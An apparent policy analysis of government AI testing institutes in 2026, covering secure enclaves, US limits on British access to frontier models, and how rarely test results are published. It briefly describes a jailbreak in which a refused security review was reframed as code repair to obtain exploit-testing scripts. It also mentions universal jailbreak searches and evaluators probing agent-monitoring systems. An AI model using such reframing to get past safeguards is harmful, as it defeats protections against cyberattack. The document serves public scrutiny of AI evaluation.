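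Enclave protection reportedly reduces performance by less than 5% if the enclave includes a suitable AI chip, but the slowdown is much larger without one. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran a compressed version of a small Llama model in an Amazon enclave that had only ordinary processors. Compared with running the uncompressed model on an unprotected AI chip, this was about 110 times slower and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12.

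### What an enclave can't settle

Researchers keep finding flaws in the hardware. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) showed that someone with physical access to a current Intel server could forge its attestation. Intel and AMD consider such attacks out of scope, so users have to trust whoever runs the data centre. Physical security isn't always enough either. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracted a root secret from an older AMD server chip. Running the same test on several makers' enclaves would make a forged result easier to spot, but Schnabl and colleagues point out that it would also make a leak more likely, because an attacker would need to break only one of them.

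Hardware that works correctly can still run faulty code. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version of the technology, says that "Attestation proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct." In the 2024 joint test of Llama, Singapore's maths score was too low, and the institutes found out why by exchanging code and logs. If they had kept these secret from one another, the error might have remained. Testing the code on a mock model first would catch some bugs, but probably not one that depends on the wording of the real model's answers.

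The agreed output can also reveal secrets. A single score reveals very little about 100 questions, but a full set of answers may reveal most of the questions. Evaluators often need the answers, and in the Google pilot AVERI's staff graded them personally. This didn't expose the prompts, because only AVERI received the answers, but it meant the developer couldn't check the grading.

Interactive red-teaming, in which testers attack a model and adjust each attempt based on its last answer, is hard to do with this procedure. The reported pilots ran prepared questions through approved code. An automated attack could run inside the enclave if the developer approved the program, but a human tester who kept changing the program would need new approval for each change. Schnabl and colleagues describe how a user could hold a private conversation with a model in an enclave. This would remove the need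 for repeated approval, but the developer could no longer see whether the tester was checking a safeguard, getting real help with a weapon, or trying to extract the model's secrets.

Successful red-teaming methods also have to be disclosed eventually, because a developer can't fix a jailbreak that UK AISI finds in a blind session until UK AISI explains how it works. The developer may also have useful advice during the test. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic's remark, after an outside audit of one of its models, that it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their methods. Bucknall and colleagues think the independence may be worth losing that help. That seems right for measuring what a model can do, but it is less convincing for repairing safeguards, where the institutes and developers already work closely together.

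Test results from an enclave can be kept private or made public. In OpenMined's system, the two parties choose whether one or both of them receive the output, and nothing requires them to tell anyone else. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the enclave signs a statement linking the exact model and test to the score, then posts it to a public log without revealing the weights or the questions. People who later use the model through an enclave can check that it is the version that passed. This would stop a developer from submitting a well-behaved model for testing and selling a different one. The public would benefit, but developers would have to agree to run their commercial services in enclaves.

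Publishing a score still wouldn't show whether the test was any good. Bucknall and colleagues find it a compelling objection that evaluations should be open so that outsiders can judge their quality. They suggest accrediting evaluators, or keeping tests private only when they bear on national security. Either could work alongside an enclave, though accreditation would need an organization to run it.

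### What it would change for an institute without access

Enclaves could help most where a developer wants to cooperate but fears losing its model. For example, an institute could study the model's internal workings by running approved code that releases only a summary. Charnock and colleagues suggest that white-box access might become suitable once privacy tools can support it reliably.

Several institutes could also test the same model together. In late 2024, US CAISI could in principle have used an enclave to run UK AISI's private hacking challenges with its own settings, without seeing the challenges. None of the reported pilots involved two institutes, and each extra party would make code review take longer.

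Singapore's experience is a useful guide to what an institute gains from an enclave today. The country could already have tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as an ordinary customer, so the enclave kept Singapore's questions private but didn't provide new access to the model.

The developer still has to agree to put its model in the enclave. Testing is mostly voluntary, and Bucknall and colleagues note that developers who dislike an evaluator's terms can refuse. An enclave removes one good reason for refusing, the risk of theft, which makes it easier to tell when a developer has other reasons. It doesn't help if a developer or its government doesn't want a foreign institute to know what the model can do, because the test result would reveal that.

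## What happened when the United States asked companies to hold models back from Britain?

In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI their new models until the US government had reviewed them. An enclave wouldn't have helped, because the US government wanted to review the models first and wasn't objecting to how Britain would test them. According to a British minister, UK AISI was testing the latest models again by mid-October. Much of what is known about the weeks in between comes from anonymous officials.

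### Mythos Preview and the June export controls

Britain had very good access in the spring. In early April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so capable at hacking that the company chose not to release it to the public. Anthropic gave it to UK AISI and to a small group of American companies that run critical technology, so that the companies could fix their own software first. UK AISI published its test results within six days of the announcement, according to Farrell (2026) in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of the institute's simulated attack on a corporate network. Farrell adds that the White House was reportedly still seeking access for American government agencies in late April.

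The British government acted on UK AISI's findings almost at once. On 15 April it told business leaders about them in its *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026), and warned that AI models could now do hacking work that used to require rare expertise.

Anthropic released two successors, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in June. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords on 16 June that UK AISI was "one of only a handful of organisations" with access to both before their release. By then nobody could use either model. Days after the release, the US government had imposed export controls that barred foreign users. One peer said Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply. The company switched the models off for everyone, presumably because it couldn't separate foreign users from the rest that quickly.

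A research paper on a possible jailbreak had triggered the controls. Katie Moussouris, a security executive whom Anthropic asked to assess the paper, believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. In iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*, she says Fable 5 refused when the researchers asked it to review code for security problems. They then asked the models to fix the code instead and, in several manual steps, turned the output into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris thought Anthropic couldn't block such requests without making the models worse at repairing software. Forty-two security professionals signed an open letter against the controls, arguing that other models, including a Chinese one, had comparable abilities. If Moussouris was right about who had read the paper, most people arguing about the controls had not seen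 the evidence for them.

The restrictions were temporary. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic got them lifted by tightening its safeguards and offering the US government more early access.

In the Lords debate, one peer said that UK AISI had found ways around the models' safeguards before launch, and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. The peer wanted the institute to have the legal power to delay or prevent launches in Britain. The minister replied that the institute had good relationships with developers and that existing regulators were best placed to deal with risks in their own sectors. Another peer, an adviser to Britain's national AI institute, predicted that the United States would restrict access to its models again. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin,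 2026) reported that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could get new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Mythos 5.1

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September with looser safeguards than its public models, and offered it only to "a set of U.S. organizations". About a week later the Financial Times reported that UK AISI hadn't received it. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing, according to ITPro, and British officials worried about a wider "protectionist shift" among American companies.

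It is uncertain whether the US government was behind the decision. The best public evidence is Anthropic's launch announcement, quoted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), which said the company was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to extend access to more domestic and international partners. So by 1 September the government evidently had some say in who else got the model. But American organisations were waiting too, which suggests a general limit on access to a dangerous model at least as much as a decision about Britain.

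On 9 September, a Cabinet Office spokesperson responded to the Financial Times report by pointing to a different company, OpenAI. The spokesperson said UK AISI had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, the previous week, before its public release. The same day, the opposition politician Ed Davey asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the report in the House of Commons. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security and said it could also help to reduce them, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. The article does not quote him on access to models.

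On 7 September Liam Byrne, who chairs Parliament's Business and Trade Committee, complained to UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that a meeting request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). Byrne's letter was about an inquiry into AI and work and didn't mention Mythos. De Zoete's letter to Byrne that month is the institute's fullest public account of the episode.

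According to de Zoete, Anthropic had made clear at the launch that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. The institute spoke daily with Anthropic and other companies, and still had early access to some of the world's most capable models. Mint quotes de Zoete as arguing that the institute's relationships let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps".

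The argument is partly right. If two companies' models have similar abilities, Britain can get a fair idea of what hackers will soon be able to do with either by testing GPT-6 Astra. But safeguards differ from one company to another, so Britain learns little from testing Astra about how easily someone could misuse Mythos 5.1. De Zoete also didn't explain why Anthropic had kept the model inside the United States, and Bloomberg reported that the company had given the institute no reason.

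### The White House request

On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy in the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers. Its sources were a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, both anonymous (CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*). An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

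The American official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, and that it was entitled to go first "because they're American companies". The first reason makes some sense, because a model that can find thousands of software flaws is a risk to every network it might attack, and each additional copy or account makes misuse more likely. The government also had recent incidents to worry about. The day before Politico's report, Australian officials had disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health data portal in June. Still, it isn't obvious why a few weeks of testing by a close ally would endanger American systems, since UK AISI had tested Mythos Preview in April and helped warn companies about it.

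The official also said that having the US review models first had "been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". This is hard to reconcile with UK AISI's testing of GPT-6 Astra before its release only a few weeks earlier. The US may have already finished reviewing Astra, or the policy may have been newer than the official implied. Nobody has said publicly whether the White House made the request before or after Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* describes Anthropic's refusal to share Mythos 5.1 as a result of the request, but Politico reported more cautiously that Anthropic appeared to be complying so far.

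It is even less clear whether the companies withheld the models they launched on 22 September. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, interpreted the request as covering Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but neither company confirmed that it had kept them from UK AISI.

The timing was awkward for Burnham, who had met President Trump in New York on 22 September. Burnham was presenting Britain as an "honest broker" that could help countries agree on a single set of AI principles, with UK AISI in a leading role. Trump called worldwide AI regulation a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Officially, the British government neither confirmed nor denied the request. A spokesperson said UK AISI was still working closely with the US government, OpenAI and Anthropic, and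 said of AI's risks that "no country can tackle them alone".

### The October reversal

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had withdrawn the request. Representatives for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026)).

Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, gave the first official account the next day, in the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. He said UK AISI was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". The government had spent weeks working with the United States and the developers to "retain" early access, including at a gathering of AI companies that King Charles hosted in Scotland (The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*). As The Indian Express pointed out, ministers never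 confirmed that the institute had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1. The government therefore could not easily say it had "regained" access to other models.

Gemini 4 Argon is also an odd choice of evidence, because Google makes it and Politico had reported a request only to OpenAI and Anthropic. Testing a Google model doesn't show that either of those companies had resumed sharing. Narayan didn't list all the models under test, and press accounts of the speech don't report that UK AISI had received Mythos 5.1.

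Narayan was "very confident" that UK AISI could test the latest models when asked how long the arrangement would last, but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology can't assume any outcome is permanent. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, which carries Bloomberg's report, describes the earlier American position as a requirement for White House approval, whereas the September reports called it a request. Neither government has published the old policy or its replacement, so outsiders can't tell whether Britain now has a standing exemption, permission for each model, or only an assurance that the White House won't object.

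At the end of November, Burnham announced that Britain would open up UK AISI's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street. He wants governments to agree on four guardrails, one of which is that independent experts can check how developers manage risks. Trump had already dismissed guardrails in September, writing that the only one AI needed was a strong and smart president (WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*).

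### Why a request was enough

UK AISI gets unreleased models under voluntary arrangements with their developers. The US government isn't a party to those arrangements, but it could interrupt them by asking a developer to stop sharing, which required no change to their terms. As far as anyone has reported, no company broke a contract with Britain, and UK AISI had no power to demand the model.

The companies had good reasons to go along with the White House. A Greek account of Politico's story, enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, describes their choice as one between refusing UK AISI and risking the administration's displeasure. Anthropic had experienced that displeasure in June, when it had to switch off its best models at 90 minutes' notice, so it was likely to feel pressure to comply with even a polite request from the same government. UK AISI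 could offer free testing and useful advice, but it had no comparable way to punish a refusal.

This gives the United States something close to originator control over information it didn't supply. The White House could prevent the exchange even though the information would have gone directly from an American company to a British institute.

A delay can do much of the damage of a ban. Suppose a developer finishes a model 40 days before its planned launch. If the US review takes the full 30 days allowed by Trump's June order, UK AISI has ten days left to test the model, well short of the 20 working days in the EU's code of practice. If the review runs late, the British tests happen after launch, when criminals can also test the model. UK AISI could at least sign up as a customer for a publicly released model, but not for Mythos 5.1, which had looser safeguards and no foreign customers.

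A British law like the one the peer proposed would give developers that want to sell a model in Britain a strong reason to let UK AISI test it. But it would have given Britain little power over Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic wasn't offering there, and it couldn't override an American export control. If the two governments gave a company contradictory orders, it would probably obey the American one and launch late in Britain, or not at all.

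### Countries with less access than Britain

Britain got its access back through a cabinet minister's lobbying, discussions at the United Nations and a royal house party. It also has a testing institute that American companies value. Most other members of the Network have much less to bargain with.

Testing bodies in other countries may have lost more than Britain's did. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had blocked access for every testing body outside the United States. The other reports mention only Britain, so the wording may be loose, but the claim fits Anthropic's statement that nobody abroad had Mythos 5.1. The reversal seems to have applied only to Britain. Bloomberg described the result as "preferential access" for UK AISI, and none of the October reports mentions Canada, Japan or Singapore getting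 the same terms.

These countries depend on Britain as well as on the United States. An institute that can't get an unreleased model might still receive a warning from UK AISI, but only if UK AISI has tested the model and is allowed to share what it found. Australia signed its agreement with Britain in May partly to learn about emerging risks this way. If the White House cuts off UK AISI's access, Australia loses that second-hand information too, even if no one has made a decision about Australia. Burnham's November offer to share the institute's expertise has the same weakness, because Britain can teach other countries how to test a model but can't promise that it will have the newest ones to test.

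The June export controls had already caused distrust. About a week after Anthropic switched off its models, AI policy specialists met at the British High Commission in Ottawa. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that speakers wanted countries such as Canada to form their own bloc, separate from the United States and China. One said people working at American AI companies were worried that their government was not "a reliable, good-faith actor". This is weak evidence of what governments think, since the speaker was anonymous and relaying other people's views. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was reportedly friendlier to the United States at the G7 summit that week and agreed that it could lead an AI coalition.

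Farrell argues that the EU should combine its legal powers over developers with technical strength like Britain's, but says it is far from doing so. The AI Office's post of lead scientific adviser, advertised in late 2024, was still empty in April 2026, and its technology specialists work on annual contracts renewable up to a total of six years. Even a fully staffed AI Office would have less influence over a model that never leaves the United States than over models that companies want to sell in Europe.

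### Would American findings have been enough?

The White House wanted to review the models first, so it could in principle have sent Britain the results. UK AISI would then have learned what Mythos 5.1 could do without anyone sending the model abroad. No public account mentions such an exchange, though it might well have been classified.

For some purposes, findings are enough. To warn its banks and power companies, a government mainly needs to know what kind of attack has become easier and how soon criminals might be able to use it. The December warning about cryptography worked roughly this way, since British officials could advise the public based on what the United States had told them. A member of the Network with only a few technical staff may even find a clear summary from an ally more useful than access to a model it can't test properly.

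But findings can't replace access for an institute whose job is to test. Scores depend heavily on prompts and settings, as the Network's pilot showed, so UK AISI would have needed the full logs to judge an American result. Without access, it couldn't have repeated the test or tried its own attacks on the safeguards, which matters because different testers find different flaws. The US review also aimed to protect American systems, while British officials might want to know about software that is common in the National Health Service but rare in the United States.

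In April the British government could warn businesses about Mythos Preview eight days after Anthropic announced it, because the findings were UK AISI's own. If Washington had shared the same findings in confidence, Britain would probably have needed permission to publish its warning letter. A US government that hadn't finished securing its own networks would have had a reason to refuse.

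## How much of what the institutes find is published?

The institutes don't publish their findings from most tests, though UK AISI published its findings on Mythos Preview within days. NIST reported in May 2026 that US CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, and by then the center had published about five reports on particular models. The British figures are older and less complete.

| Institute | Tests reported | Published reports on named models | Developers concerned |
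|---|---|---|---|
| US CAISI | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 | 5 by May 2026, 7 by the end of July | Anthropic and OpenAI (US); DeepSeek (2 reports), Moonshot AI (2) and Z.ai (China) |
| UK AISI | 16 models by January 2025 | At least 2 by January 2025, at least 4 by the end of July 2026 | Anthropic (2) and OpenAI (US); Moonshot AI (China) |

The two institutes wrote three of these reports together, so those appear in both rows. The table leaves out the Network's joint tests, which were mainly about method. NIST's news list doesn't include every report, so US CAISI may have published a few more. Five out of more than 40 is less than one in eight. The share is a little higher if each model counts as a separate evaluation, because one of the five reports covered several DeepSeek models.

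The British total comes from TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). UK AISI has tested many models since then, but the government doesn't routinely name them. In January 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether the institute had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before their release, as it had with Google's Gemini 3. According to Hansard, the government replied that it "does not give a running commentary" on which models it is testing or has access to, because of commercial and security sensitivities. The institute aims to publish results "where possible".

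Ministers and officials have made exceptions, naming Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, GPT-6 Astra in September and Gemini 4 Argon in October. Each time, naming the models helped to answer doubts about Britain's access to American models or its ability to deal with them. The sensitivities evidently don't always prevent disclosure, and the public is more likely to hear about a model that UK AISI has tested than about one it couldn't get access to.

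### Why most American reports are about Chinese models

US CAISI has published only two reports on American models, the joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 from late 2024. All five reports it has published since changing its name in June 2025 are about Chinese models.

The first of these, in September 2025, found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. Later that year US CAISI judged Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's. In spring 2026 it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Reports on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July.

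Part of this pattern has an innocent explanation. Chinese developers usually let anyone download their models, so US CAISI can test them without signing a confidentiality agreement and has no relationship with the developer to protect. This can't explain the whole pattern, because OpenAI has also released downloadable models, under the name gpt-oss, and none of the seven reports is about them. The center's remit doesn't explain the rest either, since its task list covers the capabilities of both "U.S. and adversary" systems.

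The reports on Chinese models are also politically useful. When the first DeepSeek evaluation came out, NIST quoted Commerce Secretary Lutnick as saying it was clear that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The department therefore has a motive to publish these reports that it wouldn't have for an unflattering report on an American company, though this doesn't make the measurements wrong.

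Evaluators can publish something about American developers despite confidentiality agreements. METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also works with confidential information from the companies. METR's *Updates* page lists eight evaluations and reviews between March and early November 2026, six about Anthropic and two about OpenAI. They include summaries of tests on unreleased models and attempts to get past the companies' systems for monitoring their own AI agents. As far as the public record shows, US CAISI published no report on an American model in that period.

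### What readers learn from different kinds of publication

US CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is the fullest recent government report on a single model, at 21 pages with appendices on the tests and methods. It concludes that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable downloadable model when it was released in June. The model's general abilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was about six months older, and its hacking abilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was about four months older.

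In the short post that accompanied the assessment, NIST (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 seemed better than other downloadable Chinese models at resisting jailbreaks and attempts to hijack an agent, but that anyone who runs such a model on their own machines can get around its safeguards. Readers of the full assessment can check how US CAISI reached its results, which is much harder with the other kinds of publication.

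A long report can still leave out a whole subject. The joint reports of late 2024 described their hacking tests in detail, but UK AISI withheld its biology findings on both of the models tested.

Short posts come out faster. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and a joint British and American post on its hacking abilities appeared a week later. The post covered a narrower set of tests than the GLM-5.2 assessment, partly because of how Moonshot hosted the model. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks based on known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious attack, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, while the best models did so in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

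Kimi K3 also attempted UK AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, and its safeguards didn't prevent the attempt. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

The post also gives some results on American models, although they are hard to use. US CAISI (2026) explains that the testers ran the closed American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, which an ordinary customer can't do. In earlier tests, four closed models had completed the attack on a small, weakly defended network, and the two best had done so in six and seven of their ten attempts. The post doesn't name these models, so the public can't tell which companies made them.

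The institutes' charts are harder still to interpret. US CAISI combines a model's results on many tests into a single score, and 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. A model that solves half the tasks of a certain difficulty would, with 400 more points, have odds of 10 to 1 and solve about 91% of them. The score shows how far one model is ahead of another but not what either can do. Kimi K3's position on the chart was also less certain than the other models' because it depended on ExploitBench alone.

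Some findings appear only in a system card, the document in which a developer describes how it tested a new model. For example, Anthropic's 2024 addendum has a single sentence about UK AISI passing results to the American institute. Because the developer writes the card, it has more control over which outside findings to include and how prominent to make them.

A system card can still contain useful information that the tester left out. After METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025, a reader asked which version of the model METR had tested. Sato replied on METR's behalf that OpenAI's system card was clearer on this point than METR's own report.

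Sometimes a partner publishes the results instead. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with US CAISI. The questions concern knowledge that someone could use for good or harm, such as how to synthesise a protein. Scale tested about 30 frontier models. Typical models answered around 50% of the questions accurately and the best about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Even when models recognised that a question could have a harmful use, they usually answered it. US CAISI had by then stopped publishing its own model results, so the public got these from Scale.

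### The Frontier AI Trends Report

UK AISI's main publication about its testing as a whole is the Frontier AI Trends Report, first published in December 2025. It draws on two years of tests, and the government intends to publish it regularly.

The headline figures show rapid progress. In 2023 models succeeded at fewer than 9% of apprentice-level hacking tasks, and by 2025 at about half. That year, for the first time, a model completed a hacking task that would require up to ten years of experience. Models could finish hour-long software engineering tasks more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% two years earlier. The length of some hacking tasks they could do unaided was doubling about every eight months.

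Safeguards had improved as well. UK AISI's testers look for universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safety rules in general, not just for one question. Finding one took minutes with one generation of models and several hours with a later one, about 40 times as long. The testers still got around the safeguards of every system they tried.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's announcement of the report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, gives these figures without naming a model or a company. It also says that protection "still varies across companies". A hospital or bank choosing between two chatbots can't tell from the announcement which company's protection is weaker.

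However, leaving out names probably lets UK AISI draw on tests it did in confidence, since a developer has less to fear from an average than from a score with its name on it. For a minister who wants to know how soon ordinary criminals will have better hacking tools, the trend matters more than which company is ahead.

The figures come from controlled tests, and the government describes them as neither a forecast nor an assessment of real-world risk. They also become outdated quickly. If the hacking tasks that models can complete kept getting longer at the same rate, they would be nearly three times as long by December 2026 as when the report came out.

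### Quick and frank publication

The institutes can publish quickly when nobody objects. UK AISI published its results on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts widely cited them, according to The New York Times.

An institute can therefore publish serious findings about an unreleased model without waiting for a launch. But publishing was easier in this case because UK AISI's results supported Anthropic's decision to hold the model back. Publishing as quickly when its findings contradicted what a developer was telling customers would be a harder test of the institute's independence.

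UK AISI published a frank letter to the prime minister on 30 November 2026. The same day, Andy Burnham read parts of it to the Liaison Committee, a group of MPs who chair other committees.

Its main conclusion was that AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The directors wrote that they were highly uncertain about this. They also thought AI had come much closer in recent months to improving itself without human involvement, as companies used AI to build their next models. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes their view that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows these techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

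This is much gloomier than the government's response to the Trends Report a year earlier, which praised "huge strides" in safeguards. Both may be right, because the letter was also about whether people could control the model, while the safeguards were designed to stop people from misusing it. A safeguard that takes hours to break is still better than one that takes minutes.

The passages Burnham read out, reproduced in LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, are judgements, not test results. They usefully tell MPs what the government's experts believe, but an outside researcher can't use them to check whether the experts are right. Publication also depended on the prime minister. 10 Downing Street says he wants other governments to adopt the principle that the public should be told about AI's risks, so keeping the letter private would have been awkward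 for him.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Sometimes outsiders can't even find out whether an institute has tested a model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, which is much the same as a system card. Three weeks later it published a simplified six-page card.

At the 2024 Seoul summit, Google and other companies promised to "publicly report" their models' capabilities and risk assessments. They also promised to disclose whether outside bodies such as government institutes took part in the testing, as Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) points out. Google's defence was that the March release was experimental and that a model card would follow at the full launch. But by then the company had made the model free to all its users.

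In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties signed an open letter of complaint organised by PauseAI (2025), a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. They asked Google to treat any model the public can use as deployed, and to publish a timetable for its safety reports. They also asked it to state, for every release, which government agencies and independent testers were involved and exactly when they tested the model.

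Around the same time, it emerged that Google hadn't given UK AISI Gemini 2.5 Pro until after its release. For five months, people who assumed the institute had checked the model before launch had no easy way to find out they were wrong. UK AISI could have corrected them in a sentence, without revealing anything about how the model worked. A list like the one the signatories wanted would also let readers work out what share of the institute's tests leads to a publication.

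### METR's redacted report and the committee's request

The dispute over METR's report on Anthropic is about evidence that outsiders know about but can't see. METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic gave them internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and about 15 interviews with key staff.

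The public version came out on 5 November. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's index of test scores gave a rate of 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. It saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months but wasn't confident of this.

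METR had submitted about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information. According to METR's account, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still tell readers what sort of access it had, that Anthropic had made cuts, and whether its conclusions depended on the missing material, as many of them did. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR acknowledged the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

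METR often has to leave something out, so the problem here was how much was cut. In its 2025 report on GPT-5, METR removed some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some details of a checklist, and Sato wrote that none of this affected the report's conclusions. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers tried to mark each place where a conclusion rested on non-public evidence. A government institute could easily do the same.

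Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions. He argued that the evidence was commercially sensitive and would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. In his statement, reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepts that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. His argument is serious when the evidence shows how to speed up research. But a company protecting its lead could be expected to make the same argument, and outsiders cannot judge how many of the cuts it justifies.

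Liam Byrne, whose House of Commons committee covers business, science and trade, asked Anthropic for METR's full report on 27 November. He gave the company a week to provide it or explain each redaction, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026). Pip White, who runs Anthropic's British and Irish business, refused on 4 December. White wrote in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026) that the omitted material was "highly commercially sensitive" and could speed up other developers, but also called METR's findings serious and agreed that the redactions made them hard to verify.

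Byrne replied the same day with a narrower request, asking for the report in confidence by 11 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material but argued that this didn't prevent Anthropic from showing it to a committee. Given the company's stated reasons, his argument is the stronger one. Rival developers can't copy a report they never see, so the remaining question is whether Anthropic trusts MPs and their staff not to leak it, which White doesn't address in the letter.

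METR is a private body, so its report is not one of the institutes' findings. The dispute still matters for parliamentary scrutiny of UK AISI, because the institute also relies on what developers agree to show it. If MPs ask for the evidence behind a warning, UK AISI may have to reply that it belongs to a company. On 30 November the prime minister told MPs that the institute feared AI was speeding up its own development. Four days later, Anthropic refused to let a committee of MPs see METR's full report, which is probably some of the best evidence on that subject. Neither White nor Byrne mentions whether UK AISI has read it.

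The committee needs such evidence because it wants a law on AI safety. In November it called for that law to create a new regulator, which could delay a model's release or pause risky training. It also wants ministers, who answer to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. The committee heard that each developer applies its own safety thresholds and judges whether its models meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. MPs will find it hard to set better thresholds if they know only the conclusions that developers let evaluators publish.

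### What a low rate of publication can show

US CAISI's low publication rate doesn't show that it is hiding bad news. NIST didn't explain what it counts as an evaluation, so the 40 evaluations could include several tests of the same model or quick checks of a single ability. Staff may not have finished writing up some completed tests, which is likely in such a small organisation. Some of the work may be classified, and some concerned models that developers hadn't yet released.

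The Associated Press contrasts AI with cars, which American officials crash-test before sharing the data with the public. A government can therefore routinely test an industry's products and publish the results. But unlike crash data, the details of a successful jailbreak can help an attacker.

Because the publication rate is so low, outsiders can't generalise from the published reports. If US CAISI had done exactly 40 evaluations, one per model, and all five published reports had described a serious flaw, the share of models with such a flaw could be anything from 12.5%, if the other 35 had none, to 100%. The published reports also aren't a random sample, since three of the first five were about Chinese developers, so the unpublished results may look different.

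An institute can remove most of this uncertainty by summarizing all its test results in one sentence. UK AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, according to The New York Times. That summary covers all the tested models without helping anyone attack a particular one. US CAISI could publish a similar summary, along with the number of evaluations that are classified, unfinished or withheld at a developer's request.

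Outsiders can learn more from a sudden change in publication than from a low rate. US CAISI's last known report on a model is the Kimi K3 post of 23 July, and Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. Some of the center's work was already classified or unfinished in the spring, when it was still publishing, so that can't explain the change unless much more of its work became classified over the summer. This is possible, because Trump's June order set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The center had also lost its director and other staff.

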